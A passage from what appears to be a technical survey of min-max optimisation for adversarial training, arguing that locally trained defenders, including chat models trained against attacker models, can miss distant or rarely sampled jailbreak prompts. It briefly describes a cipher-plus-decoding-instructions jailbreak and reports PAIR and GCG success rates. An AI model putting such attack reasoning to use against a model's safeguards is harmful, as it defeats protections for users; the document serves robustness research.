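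Later work removed the assumption about PPAD for methods that use only payoffs and gradients. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) added gates whose behaviour an algorithm can discover only by evaluating the payoff. It proved that the number of evaluations can grow exponentially with d, even when 1/ε grows only polynomially. This rules out a general polynomial guarantee for GDA, extragradient and any similar method.

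These points remain hard to compute even when the payoff formula is simple. In *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) proved PPAD-hardness for quadratic payoffs that have no squared terms and in which each variable appears in at most three terms. In *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026) independently proved hardness for quadratic payoffs.

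### Why minimising one function is easier

When gradient descent minimizes a single function g with a step size of 1/L, each step lowers g by at least |∇g|²/(2L). Suppose that g lies between 0 and 1, L is 1, and the goal is a gradient no longer than 0.01. Until gradient descent reaches the goal, every step lowers g by at least 0.00005, so it needs at most 20,000 steps, regardless of the number of variables.

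Here g is a potential, a quantity that falls at every step and can't fall forever. Min-max training has no such quantity in general. In the game (x − y)², with both numbers starting at 0, the attacker gains by moving to 1, and the defender gains by following. The attacker then gains by moving back to 0, and the defender gains by following again. Each move helped the player who made it, but the pair is back where it started. A potential can't exist here because it would have to be lower at the end than at the start, even though the two points are the same.

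Derivatives also show that the update directions in GDA are generally not the gradient of any function. A field of directions is a gradient only if its matrix of derivatives is symmetric. In GDA, the derivative of the defender's direction with respect to y is −C, and that of the attacker's direction with respect to x is Cᵀ. The matrix is symmetric only if C = 0, which means neither player's choice affects the other's slope.

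Daskalakis and colleagues explain why their construction fails for minimisation. If a long line were hidden in a function that one player minimises, the function would have to decrease along the whole line. Computing its value at a point would then require knowing how far along the line the point is, which is as hard as following the line to it. In a min-max game, the payoff can repeat every few moves along the line, so a short program can compute it from the point's immediate surroundings.

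Minimisation becomes hard if ε has to shrink exponentially as the number of variables grows. Min-max problems are already hard to solve to very high accuracy when each player controls only one number. A grid search then takes roughly 1/ε² evaluations, which is manageable for moderate accuracy. But Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026) prove in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that every deterministic method needs at least on the order of 1/√ε evaluations in the worst case. Each further decimal digit of accuracy multiplies this lower bound by about 3.2.

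### Limits of the results and easy cases

These theorems are about worst-case payoffs, which their proofs build to encode hard problems. None of them shows that the loss of an image classifier or a chat model has this structure. The constants are also extreme in Bernasconi and Castiglioni's game, where each player has more than 2⁶⁴ variables (about 2 × 10¹⁹) and ε is below 10⁻⁴². A tighter proof might make these numbers less extreme, but the theorem is about how difficulty grows with size, so it sets no limit for a network of any particular size.

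Bernasconi and Castiglioni present hardness as a fundamental reason for the trouble practitioners have with adversarial training, but the proof doesn't establish this. Gradient descent-ascent also spirals away from the solution for the payoff xy, which is trivial to compute, so a failed run doesn't indicate a payoff whose solution is hard to compute. Worst-case hardness doesn't imply failure in practice either. Minimising a training loss globally is NP-hard in general, but developers routinely reach low losses.

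Except for the bounds on the number of evaluations, the hardness results for local points assume that PPAD differs from P. The 2024 proof for linked constraints works at a fixed ε, but the proofs for separate constraints need ε to shrink as the problem grows. Bernasconi and Castiglioni leave open how hard the problem with separate constraints is at a fixed ε. The related PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, which is about circuits rather than min-max problems, states that it is PPAD-hard even to approximately satisfy all but a small fixed fraction of a circuit's gates. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI has announced a proof, but the paper itself still treats the conjecture as an assumption.

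The theorems also allow for payoffs with helpful structure. Several such cases have fast algorithms:

| Case | Condition | What an algorithm can find |
|---|---|---|
| Convex-concave | The payoff is convex in x and concave in y, and each player has its own convex constraints | An approximate global equilibrium, in time polynomial in d and log(1/ε) |
| Nonconvex-concave | The payoff is concave in y for every x, with separate convex constraints | An approximate stationary point, in time polynomial in d and 1/ε |
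| Matrix game | Each side is a single player who randomises over a finite list of options | An exact equilibrium, by linear programming |
| Regular attacker curvature | B is nonsingular wherever the attacker's gradient is zero, along with the other conditions of Dong and colleagues | An approximate stationary point, with about 1/ε² gradient evaluations |

The hidden convexity that Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis use for very wide networks is another such case.

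The nonconvex-concave case applies when the attacker mixes a fixed list of attacks. If attack k causes a loss ℓ_k(x) and has weight y_k, the payoff Σ y_k ℓ_k(x) is linear in the weights, and therefore concave, however complicated the network is. At an approximate stationary point, no other mixture of the listed attacks increases the payoff by more than ε, but an attack missing from the list can. Pixel attacks fall outside this case because their payoff isn't concave in the perturbation.

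A matrix game requires a complete list of each side's options, which is impractical for chat models because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token prompts. It also requires that the members of each side be able to coordinate their random choices. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding an equilibrium is again PPAD-complete when each side has two players who randomise independently.

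## What a local point guarantees against a distant attack

Suppose that training does reach a local minimax point (x*, y*). Two statements then hold:

- There is a radius r > 0 such that f(x*, y) ≤ f(x*, y*) for every permitted attack y within r of y*.
- For every small enough ε, no defender sufficiently close to x* has a lower value of g_ε, the largest payoff the attacker can reach within ε of y*.

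The definition ensures that r exists but doesn't give its size, and Hu and Simchi-Levi let their algorithm try a series of search radii for this reason. The condition B ≺ 0 doesn't give the size either, because it describes the curvature at a single point. A developer would also need to know how fast the curvature changes. Suppose the payoff curves downward at y* by at least μ in every direction, and the curvature changes by at most M per unit of distance. At distance d from y*, the payoff is then at most

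f(x*, y*) − μd²/2 + Md³/6,

so r is at least 3μ/M. For a large network no one has a useful value of M, and for a ReLU network there is none, because the slope jumps at the kinks.

### The deviation gain

Neither statement limits the payoff outside the radius. Take any game f with a local minimax point (x*, y*), and let b(y) be a smooth function that is 0 within r of y* and 1 at some permitted attack y′ further away. The new game f(x, y) + K·b(y) has the same payoffs near y*, so (x*, y*) is still a local minimax point with the same gradients and curvature. But φ(x*) is now at least f(x*, y′) + K, where K can be as large as we like. If the extra term also falls to zero as the defender moves away from x*, distant defenders keep their old worst-case loss, and x* can be arbitrarily worse. No test that uses only payoffs and derivatives near the pair can distinguish the two games.

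The only thing that does follow about φ is a lower bound. Since g_ε(x) ≤ φ(x) and g_ε(x*) = f(x*, y*), every defender near x* has

φ(x) ≥ f(x*, y*).

A local minimax point shows that the worst-case payoff at x* and its neighbours is at least the training payoff, but it gives no upper bound.

The missing quantity is the deviation gain,

φ(x*) − f(x*, y*),

which is what an attacker gains by leaving the attack found in training for the best attack anywhere. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when y* is a best attack overall. If the payoff has a fixed range, the deviation gain does too, but this may not help much. An attack success rate of 2% at y* leaves room for a gain of 98 percentage points.

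Stationary points that aren't local minimax points can have a deviation gain for a simpler reason. In the regression example of Dong and colleagues, the gain is 12.5 because the label at the stationary point equals the prediction, which is the attacker's worst choice. That point can't be a local minimax point, because the attacker could gain by changing the label slightly. At a local minimax point, the attacker may still have a better attack beyond a dip in the payoff.

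### A defender that training makes worse

Jin and colleagues use the payoff

f(x, y) = 0.2xy − cos y,

with x between −1 and 1 and y between −2π and 2π, to show that a best defender need not be stationary. The same payoff shows how local training can go wrong.

1. At x = 0 the payoff is −cos y. Its maximum is 1, which the attacker reaches at y = π and at y = −π, so φ(0) = 1.
2. For any x, the attacker's slope is 0.2x + sin y. It is zero at π + arcsin(0.2x) and at −π + arcsin(0.2x), and both are local maxima. Their payoffs are s(x) + 0.2πx and s(x) − 0.2πx, where s(x) = √(1 − 0.04x²) + 0.2x·arcsin(0.2x) always lies between 1 and about 1.02.
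3. The best attack is the better of these two, since attacks at the ends of the range never achieve more than 0.26. The worst-case loss is therefore φ(x) = s(x) + 0.2π|x|, and the best defender is x = 0.
4. Start training at this best defender, with the attack at π. The defender's slope is 0.2y, or about 0.63, so the defender lowers x.
5. The attacker searches locally and moves to the new maximum near π. The defender's slope there is still positive, so x keeps falling. If the attacker finds the local maximum exactly in each round and the defender's step size is 0.1, x reaches its limit of −1 after 17 rounds.
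6. The attack is now y* = π − arcsin(0.2), or about 2.94, and the payoff is 0.39. The defender would lose by raising x and isn't allowed to lower it. The attacker is at a strict local maximum. The pair is therefore a local Nash equilibrium of the constrained game.
7. An attacker who jumps to the other maximum, at about −3.34, obtains 1.65. The deviation gain is 0.4π, or about 1.26.

| Defender x | Payoff of the attack near π | Worst-case loss φ(x) | Deviation gain |
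|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.69 | 1.32 | 0.63 |
| −1 | 0.39 | 1.65 | 1.26 |

Training from x = 0 lowers the training payoff by 61% but raises the worst-case loss by 65%, to the highest value of any permitted defender. If the attack had started near −π, training would have moved x to 1, where the worst-case loss is equally high.

A larger neighbourhood would not necessarily have helped. At x = −1, the attack y* is at least as good as every other attack within a distance of about 4.57, in a range only 12.6 wide. The curvature bound above guarantees a radius of about 2.9, since μ = 0.98 and M = 1. The pair also meets the stricter of the two local definitions, and the defender's choice is the best response to y* among all permitted defenders.

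Mądry and colleagues knew that their search finds only local maxima. In an appendix, they apply Danskin's theorem to a smaller set of attacks on which the attack found by the search is the best one. They conclude that the defender's step lowers the worst-case loss over this smaller set. This is correct, apart from the problem of tied attacks that Latorre and colleagues found, but the example shows that the guarantee can be weak. Training there finds the exact solution of a restricted game in which the attacker must choose y between 0 and 2π. In that game, x = −1 is the best defender, and its true worst-case loss is 0.39.

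*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the defender's update can be misleading when the attack is far from the best one. Here the update has the wrong sign. At x = −1, the slope of the payoff under the tracked attack is about 0.59, so the update keeps x as low as possible. But the slope of φ is about −0.67, so the defender should raise x. Each of the 17 updates increased the worst-case loss.

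### Balancing two distant attacks

As in the game y² − 2xy, the best defender has to balance two equally strong attacks. The pairs (0, π) and (0, −π) are both global minimax points, but neither is stationary, because the defender's slope is 0.2π at the first and −0.2π at the second. Near x = 0, φ(x) is approximately 1 + 0.63|x|, so its graph is V-shaped and has no single slope at its lowest point.

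Danskin's theorem describes the slopes of φ at such kinks. The version in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) applies when the payoff is convex in x for every attack, which holds here because the payoff is linear in x. The possible slopes of φ at a kink, known as its subdifferential, are then all the weighted averages of the defender's gradients at the tied best attacks. At x = 0 these slopes run from −0.2π to 0.2π. This range includes zero, so x = 0 minimises φ.

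The weights that produce zero also have a meaning in the game. Suppose the attacker tosses a fair coin between π and −π. The expected payoff is

½(1 + 0.2πx) + ½(1 − 0.2πx) = 1,

whatever the defender does. This proves that no defender can guarantee a loss below 1. The defender x = 0 and the coin toss together form a mixed Nash equilibrium, although the defender doesn't randomise. A training loop that keeps only one attack therefore discards information that it needs to recognise the best defender.

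Text classifiers can have the same problem, since one text may have several worst-case adversarial versions, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) notes.

The best defender can also fail second-order tests. Jin and colleagues add −0.03x² to the payoff, which leaves (0, −π) a global minimax point. The slope in x there is still −0.2π, so the point fails the first-order condition for a local minimax point. It also fails the second-order condition, because the Schur complement is −0.06 + 0.04 = −0.02, which is negative. An algorithm that accepts only local minimax points would therefore reject the best defender in this game.

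### If the payoff is concave in the attack

The deviation gain is zero if f(x*, y) is concave in y and the permitted attacks form a convex set. Suppose some distant attack y′ were better than y*. By concavity, a point a fraction t of the way from y* to y′ would then have a payoff of at least

(1 − t)·f(x*, y*) + t·f(x*, y′),

which is greater than f(x*, y*) for every t > 0. Since t can be as small as we like, there would be better attacks arbitrarily close to y*, and y* would not be a local maximum.

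When the deviation gain is zero, the earlier lower bound becomes φ(x) ≥ φ(x*) for all defenders x near x*, so x* locally minimises the true worst-case loss. For a global guarantee, Zhang and colleagues also assume that the payoff is convex in x, which makes an interior local minimax point a Nash equilibrium.

Pixel attacks on neural networks don't meet the condition, because a ReLU classifier's loss is convex in the pixels between its kinks, and the proof needs it to be concave. A developer can make a smooth payoff concave by subtracting a penalty for distance, for example (λ/2)d² for an attack at distance d from the original input, with λ larger than the payoff's greatest upward curvature. But the result then applies to an attacker who faces this penalty, and an attacker without it can exceed the penalised worst case by up to λd²/2. In the cosine game λ has to be at least 1, so with y =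 0 as the original input, this bound is at least 5.6 for the attack at −3.34, more than four times the actual deviation gain.

For prompts, the payoff is linear in the attacker's probabilities and therefore concave, so it meets the condition. But checking that the attacker's strategy is locally best then amounts to a global search. Moving a tiny amount of probability to any prompt counts as a small change, however different that prompt is from the ones the attacker currently writes. To confirm that no such change helps, a developer would have to know that no prompt does better than the current average.

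### If every local maximum is global

The deviation gain is zero whenever every local maximum of f(x*, y) is also a global one, so the argument does not need concavity. The reverse result of Jin and colleagues, that a global minimax point is also a local one, requires the same condition for every defender, along with strong downward curvature around the maxima. Its proof tracks how the attack changes as the defender moves.

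1. At a global minimax point, y* is a best attack, so the attacker's gradient is zero and B ≺ 0.
2. If the defender moves by a small amount u, there is still a local maximum nearby, at approximately y* − B⁻¹Cᵀu.
3. By assumption this local maximum is global, so its payoff is the worst-case loss of the new defender, which can't be lower than φ(x*).
4. The attacker therefore has a reply that cancels the defender's gain, and the distance to it shrinks in proportion to u. This is the definition of a local minimax point.

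The cosine game fails at the third step because its two maxima tie only at x = 0. After any move by the defender, one is higher than the other by 0.4π|x|.

Some classifiers do meet the condition without being concave. For a linear two-class classifier, the cross-entropy depends only on the margin (the correct class's score minus the other's) and falls as the margin grows. The margin is linear in the pixels, so the attacker can improve any attack that doesn't minimise it by moving slightly towards one that does, which means that every local maximum of the loss is a global maximum.

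This can fail with three classes, even when the classifier is linear. Suppose the attacker chooses a single number δ between −1 and 1, and the scores are 0 for the correct class, 2δ − 1 for the second class and −4δ − 1 for the third. At δ = 1 the loss is 1.32, and any small allowed change lowers it. At δ = −1 the loss is 3.05, because the classifier confuses the input with the third class. A local search that starts by moving towards the second class ends at δ = 1 and misses this higher loss, so the deviation gain is 1.74.

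Optimisation theory often assumes a quantitative version of the condition,

|∇ᵧf(x, y)| ≥ c·(φ(x) − f(x, y))^θ,

for some positive constants c and θ. With θ = ½ this is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality, and with more general exponents it is the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz (KL) inequality. It makes a small gradient informative. Under the PL inequality, the deviation gain is at most the square of the attacker's gradient divided by c². Dong and colleagues caution that such conditions may be hard to satisfy. The cosine game violates them for every c, since at the trained pair the attacker's gradient is zero and the deviation gain is 1.26.

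*A first-order method for nonconvex-nonconcave minimax problems under a local Kurdyka-Lojasiewicz condition* (2025) requires the Kurdyka-Lojasiewicz inequality to hold only near the best attacks, so inferior local maxima can exist elsewhere. But Dong and colleagues point out that the method then has to start with an attack that is already nearly the best. The weaker condition therefore helps a developer keep track of the best attack only after a search has found it.

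For neural networks, Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis provide the most direct support. They derive a PL condition for both players from the hidden convex-concave structure of the games they study. Their result requires a network width on the order of n³/d for n training samples with d numbers each. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR10, that is about 40 billion hidden units, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

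A second result in the same paper is closer to a pixel attack, because the weights of both networks stay fixed and the players choose inputs. If the weights are random, alternating gradient steps again find an approximate equilibrium with high probability. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis note that gradient methods can end at spurious local optima for specially constructed networks. A trained network is neither random nor built to cause failure, so the theorem does not establish whether gradient steps would find an approximate equilibrium for it.

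The experiments of Mądry and colleagues are more encouraging, because the many local maxima they found around an image had similar losses. If these maxima are typical, the deviation gain would be small for pixel attacks, but the experiments can't rule out a better maximum that random starts rarely reach.

A local guarantee is less reassuring for text. If a small change means replacing one token, each of the roughly 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token prompts has only about a million neighbours. An attack may also need two changes at once. Suppose a chat model answers a harmful request only if the request is in a cipher and the prompt explains how to decode it. The cipher alone produces a confused reply, and the explanation alone makes the request look more suspicious. The plain request can then be a better attack than any of its neighbours but much worse than the combination.

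### If the payoff has limited slope

A third condition makes no assumption about the shape of the payoff. Suppose f(x*, y) is Lipschitz in y with constant K, meaning that it never changes by more than K per unit of distance. Along the straight line from y* to any other attack, the payoff can then rise by at most K times the distance, so

φ(x*) − f(x*, y*) ≤ K·R,

where R is the distance from y* to the furthest permitted attack. This bounds the deviation gain without a search, and it doesn't even require y* to be a local maximum.

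The bound is usually too large to be useful. In the cosine game, K is 1.2 and R is 9.2, which gives a bound of 11, but the actual gain is 1.26. No payoff in the game exceeds 2.26, and that fact alone gives a better bound of 1.87.

For images, the distances are at least short. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, opposite corners of the CIFAR10 budget used by Mądry and colleagues are about 3.5 apart in Euclidean distance. Keeping the deviation gain below 0.5 for an attack at a corner would require the loss to change by less than 0.14 per unit of distance.

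Language models are much further from having a useful constant. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) keeps the Lipschitz constant of transformers, the standard architecture for language models, under a limit throughout training. A model with 145 million parameters and a constant below 10 predicted internet text with 21% accuracy. Matching the 39.4% accuracy of an ordinary baseline required raising the limit to 10²⁶⁴. This limit is only an upper bound, so the network's true constant may be far smaller, but bounding the deviation gain by 10²⁶⁴ times a distance gives no practical guarantee. Researchers working on certified defences look for tighter bounds around particular inputs.

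With discrete text, the natural distance is the number of tokens that differ. An attack success rate can't rise by more than 1, so for 20-token prompts that differ in every token, the Lipschitz bound is informative only if K is below 1/20. Replacing any single token would then have to change the chance of a harmful reply by less than five percentage points. A single word can reverse the meaning of a request, so a model that responds sensibly to its input is unlikely to meet this condition for every prompt.

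### Distant improvements for the defender

The defender may also have something better far away. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis measure distance from equilibrium by the Nash gap, which combines the two players' possible gains:

max over y of f(x*, y) − min over x of f(x, y*)
= [φ(x*) − f(x*, y*)] + [f(x*, y*) − min over x of f(x, y*)].

The first bracket is the deviation gain, and the second is what the defender would gain by switching to the best response to y*. Neither can be negative, so the deviation gain is no larger than their sum, the Nash gap. A small Nash gap is therefore good evidence of robustness, but a large one is harder to interpret because it may come mostly from the second bracket.

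In the cosine game, the pair (0, π) has a Nash gap of 0.63, all of it from the defender, who could lower the payoff to 0.37 by moving to −1 if the attack stayed at π. A developer has no reason to make this move, because 0 is already the best defender and its measured loss of 1 is its true worst case. At the trained pair, the Nash gap is 1.26, all of it from the attacker. The defender's bracket is zero there, although the defender at x = 0 has a much lower worst-case loss. This bracket compares defenders against a single attack, so it doesn't show whether a more robust defender exists.

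The gap between the trained defender and the best one is φ(x*) minus the lowest φ of any defender. Suppose training stops at a defender with a worst-case loss of 0.3 and a deviation gain of zero, while a distant set of weights would achieve 0.1. The developer has missed better weights, but the measured loss of 0.3 is correct, and the developer can decide whether it is low enough for release. No outsider can exploit the existence of the better weights. A positive deviation gain means that the measured loss is lower than the true worst-case loss, and anyone who finds the distant attack can use it against the released model.

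## Small changes to weights, inputs and prompt distributions

A local guarantee covers only attacks close to y*, and which attacks are close depends on how the developer represents the attacker's choice. The variable y can be an input, the weights of an attacker network, or a probability distribution over prompts. A new attack can be close to y* in one of these spaces and far from it in another.

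| Space | A small change | What a local optimum rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels or embeddings of an input | Every number moves slightly | Better attacks that nearly coincide with the current input |
| Weights of an attacker network | Every weight moves slightly | Better attackers that behave almost like the current one |
| Distribution over prompts | A little probability moves to any other prompts | Every better prompt, however different |

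Images have a natural small step because a pixel value can change by any amount, but text has no such step. If distance means the number of tokens that differ, the smallest step is one token. Within any smaller radius a prompt has no neighbours, so every prompt is trivially a local maximum. An attacker can instead alter the embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent tokens. Embeddings can change gradually, but almost every altered list matches no real token, so an attacker can't enter it as text.

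Researchers also use several other measures of distance for prompts. Liu and colleagues compare attacks by the word sequences they share (Self-BLEU) and by the angle between sentence vectors. They also record the base model's perplexity, which is higher for text to which the model assigns lower probability. These scores measure how varied the attacks are but don't limit the attacker. A separate check on the rewritten prompt sets that limit. Liu and colleagues reward the attacker if the rewrite has the same label as the seed request, harmful or harmless, so a switch to an entirely different harmful request still passes. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter check. A judge model decides whether the rewrite keeps the meaning of the seed, and a rewrite that fails loses to any rewrite that passes.

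None of these measures ensures that nearby prompts get similar replies, since a one-word change can reverse the meaning of a request. Two prompts with no words in common can also have the same meaning.

### Shifting probability to a better prompt

Fix the defender x. Let q_i be the probability that the attacker sends prompt i, and u_i the defender's average loss on that prompt. The payoff is

f(x, q) = Σ q_i u_i,

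which is linear in q. If some prompt j has a higher loss than the current average, moving a share t of every prompt's probability to it raises the payoff by

t·(u_j − f(x, q)),

however small t is. A local maximum is therefore a global one, as for any concave payoff, and the deviation gain is zero.

Suppose that the attacker's current prompts succeed 2% of the time and an unused prompt would succeed 90% of the time. Moving a thousandth of the probability to that prompt raises the success rate to 2.088%. The increase is the same whether the new prompt resembles the old ones or is in another language.

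### When network weights produce the distribution

An attacker network can't move probability between prompts freely. A small change to 8 billion weights can move the distribution in at most 8 billion independent directions, but there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token prompts. So there is generally no small weight change that raises the probability of one chosen prompt and scales down all the others by the same factor.

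This is enough to create false local optima, even with one weight and three prompts. Let the weight w lie between 0 and 4, and let the probability of prompt i be proportional to exp(−5(w − i)²) for i = 1, 2, 3. Prompts 1, 2 and 3 succeed 30%, 0% and 90% of the time. At w = 0 the attacker almost always sends prompt 1, and the payoff is 0.30. Raising w moves probability to prompt 2 first, so the payoff falls below 0.01 at w = 2 before rising to 0.90 at w = 4. So w = 0 is a local maximum with a deviation gain of 0.60. In the space of distributions, moving a share t of the probability from prompt 1 to prompt 3 would gain 0.6t, but no small change in w produces that shift.

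*Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras, 2019) proves a general version for games that are bilinear in the players' outputs. It constructs functions from weights to outputs for which GDA converges to false equilibria from a set of starting weights with positive volume. The false equilibria come from local optima in these functions. The proof doesn't show that trained language models contain such functions, and large networks may have fewer bad optima than small ones.

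### Prompts that training never samples

A network can fail to find a winning prompt even where there is no false optimum. Language models turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function. In its simplest form every prompt has its own score θ_i, and

q_i = exp(θ_i) / Σ_k exp(θ_k).

Raising θ_i slightly changes q_i at the rate q_i(1 − q_i) and every other q_k at the rate −q_i q_k. Adding up the effects on the payoff gives

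∂f/∂θ_i = q_i·(u_i − f(x, q)).

The factor in brackets is the prompt's advantage, the amount by which the prompt beats the current average. A prompt with a probability of 10⁻⁹ and an advantage of 0.88 has a slope of 8.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. A mediocre prompt with a probability of 0.1 and an advantage of 0.05 has a slope almost six million times as large.

For example, suppose an attacker has only two prompts, which succeed 2% and 90% of the time, and starts by sending the better one with probability 10⁻⁹. Gradient ascent on the probabilities, corrected so that they still add up to 1, raises this probability to about 0.44 in one step of size 1. Gradient ascent on the scores, with the same step size, needs about 570 million steps to raise it to one half. The gradient with respect to the scores is so small at the start that a test for small gradients would accept the starting point.

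That calculation uses exact gradients, whereas real training estimates them from the prompts the attacker writes. Liu and colleagues trained for 200 steps with 128 examples per step (32 on each of four parallel workers), for a total of about 25,600 conversations. Half of these used seed requests without rewriting, so the attacker wrote only about 12,800 prompts. A prompt with a probability of 10⁻⁹ has about a 1 in 78,000 chance of appearing among them. The chance rises to 1.3% for a probability of 10⁻⁶ and 72% for 10⁻⁴.

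q_i makes more sense as the total probability of all wordings of one trick than as the probability of an exact string, since every individual prompt is extremely rare. The self-play attacks of Liu and colleagues had a perplexity of 24.74 under the base model, and a 20-token prompt with that perplexity has a probability of about 10⁻²⁸. A trick with many wordings may be easy to find even though each wording is unlikely.

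The problem also goes beyond the simple table of scores. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove for softmax language models that the gradient for a given input is at most

6·N·J·s^(2/3),

where N is the output length, J bounds how strongly the weights affect the token scores, and s is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's own outputs. For an attacker, the input is a seed request and the outputs are its rewrites. If nearly all rewrites fail equally, s is close to zero and so is the gradient, whether or not a better rewrite exists. The Adam optimiser doesn't solve this, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch and the other inputs still dominate.

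Razin and colleagues found many inputs of this kind in three of the seven text-generation datasets they examined. Higher learning rates, changes in sampling temperature and a bonus for randomness did not fix the problem. Supervised training on good outputs helped much more, and for some datasets, training on 1% of the inputs was enough to reach 96% of the reward obtained by training on all of them. This supports Wen and colleagues' choice to start with worked examples of attacks. But examples make similar tricks more likely, so an unfamiliar trick may remain as rare as before.

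Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, estimate how many reward queries it takes to find a rare output. They train the last layer of a language model on tasks with a single correct answer, to which the base model gives probability α. A variant of policy gradient then needs on the order of 1/α reward queries, or about a billion judged attempts when α = 10⁻⁹. This estimate leaves out the target accuracy and a factor for how clearly the model's features separate right from wrong tokens. They also prove that no method with access to only the base model and the final reward can do much better in the worst case.

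With a vocabulary of 50,000, rewarding the attacker for every correct token cuts the worst-case number of queries for a 20-token answer from about 10⁹⁴ to about a million. Attackers rarely have such a reward. In the earlier example of a cipher and its decoding instructions, each half of the attack works worse alone than the plain request, so a judge that scored partial prompts would steer the attacker away from both.

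These bounds are too pessimistic when tricks are related. When one prompt succeeds, the resulting update changes weights that also affect other prompts, and an attacker can reach a rare trick through a series of easier ones, each of which already works somewhat. Without such a series, the gradient contains no information about the trick.

### The KL penalty as a soft neighbourhood

Chat-model training usually adds a penalty for moving away from a reference model, often the model from which training started. If p_i is the reference probability of prompt i, the attacker maximises

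Σ q_i u_i − β Σ q_i ln(q_i / p_i).

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from q to p, which is zero when the distributions agree, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative in each q_i to a common constant, so that the probabilities still add up to 1, gives

q_i = p_i·exp(u_i / β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of the numerators. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) has the full derivation. The best attacker under the penalty keeps the reference distribution but multiplies each probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the prompt's success.

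In the two-prompt example this factor favours the better prompt by exp(0.88/β). Its final probability changes abruptly with β:

| β | Advantage factor | Final probability of a prompt that starts at 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6,600 | 0.0000066 |
| 0.05 | 4.4 × 10⁷ | 0.04 |
| 0.04 | 3.6 × 10⁹ | 0.78 |
| 0.01 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | practically 1 |

The penalty therefore acts as a soft neighbourhood around the reference distribution p. It is zero at p, so the attacker gains by moving only if the payoff rises by more than β times the divergence. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the best attacker must lie within a divergence of 1/β from p. Putting all probability on a prompt with reference probability p_j gives a divergence of ln(1/p_j), which is 20.7 for p_j = 10⁻⁹. This is within the limit of 100 at β = 0.01 but exceeds the limit of 10 at β = 0.1.

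The same comparison bounds the best penalised attacker's deviation gain. Let j be the best prompt overall. An attacker who always sent j would score φ(x) − β·ln(1/p_j) after the penalty, and the best penalised attacker scores at least as much. Its deviation gain is therefore at most β·ln(1/p_j), which is about 0.21 for β = 0.01 and p_j = 10⁻⁹. The bound grows slowly as prompt j becomes rarer, but it applies only at the exact optimum of the penalised problem.

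Training may stop far from that optimum. The penalised objective is strongly concave in q, so Paulus and colleagues can prove that their game has a unique equilibrium when each player can choose every probability separately. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that any other policy falls short by exactly β times its divergence from the optimum. In the two-prompt example with β = 0.01, the shortfall at the start is 0.67. But the slope for each score is multiplied by q_i, and the penalty adds nothing to the slope at the start, where q = p. Strong concavity in the probabilities therefore doesn't help the attacker find the rare prompt through its scores.

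Liu and colleagues used β = 0.01 and Paulus and colleagues used 0.1, but the values aren't comparable because Paulus and colleagues' method infers rewards from pairwise preferences. Under that method, a prompt that wins 99% of comparisons with another has a reward 4.6 units higher, which at β = 0.1 multiplies its relative odds at the optimum by about 10²⁰. With either setting, failure to sample a good trick is probably a greater obstacle than the penalty's effect at the optimum.

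*ARMOR* (2026) explains that the penalty is also lopsided, because it discourages outputs that are unlikely under the reference model but not the loss of outputs that the reference model would produce. An attacker can drop outputs that make up 90% of the reference model's probability and incur a penalty of only β·ln 10, or 0.023 at β = 0.01. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalised optimum gives every possible output some probability and concludes that the attacker can't collapse onto a few. This is weak protection in practice. At β = 0.01, the probability of a prompt that succeeds half the time, relative to one that always succeeds, falls to about 2 × 10⁻²² of its original value, so training will never sample it. A larger β preserves more variety but restricts exploration. In training on mathematics, *PrAg-PO* (2026) found that a coefficient of 0.04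 delayed collapse but gave much lower accuracy than the paper's own method of varying the prompts.

The reference model also affects which attacks the defender learns to resist. Paulus and colleagues use the penalty partly to keep prompts human-readable. PAIR, which uses a language model to refine readable prompts, had a success rate of 7.2% against their Qwen2.5-7B defender, compared with 45.0% against the original model. GCG, which searches for token strings that are often unreadable, had a success rate of 25.3%, compared with 61.6% against the original model. GCG also uses the defender's gradients, so readability may not explain the whole difference between the two attacks, but the defence was clearly weaker against prompts unlike those the attacker produced in training.

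### Games that are convex-concave in the networks' outputs

Some games have a simple structure that the weights hide. In these games the payoff can be written as

f(x, y) = L(F(x), G(y)),

where F and G turn weights into outputs, and L is convex in the defender's outputs and concave in the attacker's. Researchers call this hidden convexity. At an equilibrium of L, neither player gains from any change in its outputs, near or far. If gradient steps on the weights reached such a point, the local problem would disappear.

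Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2021), in *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent*, prove that GDA does reach one in the limit of very small steps, under three conditions:

- L is strictly convex for the defender or strictly concave for the attacker.
- Each output has its own separate weights.
- Each output starts away from its stationary points and can reach its equilibrium value by following its own gradient up or down.

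If L is only bilinear, GDA may cycle forever, but adding a small regularising term makes it converge to the equilibrium of a slightly different game. A KL penalty can supply the missing curvature, but a language model still uses the same weights for every prompt.

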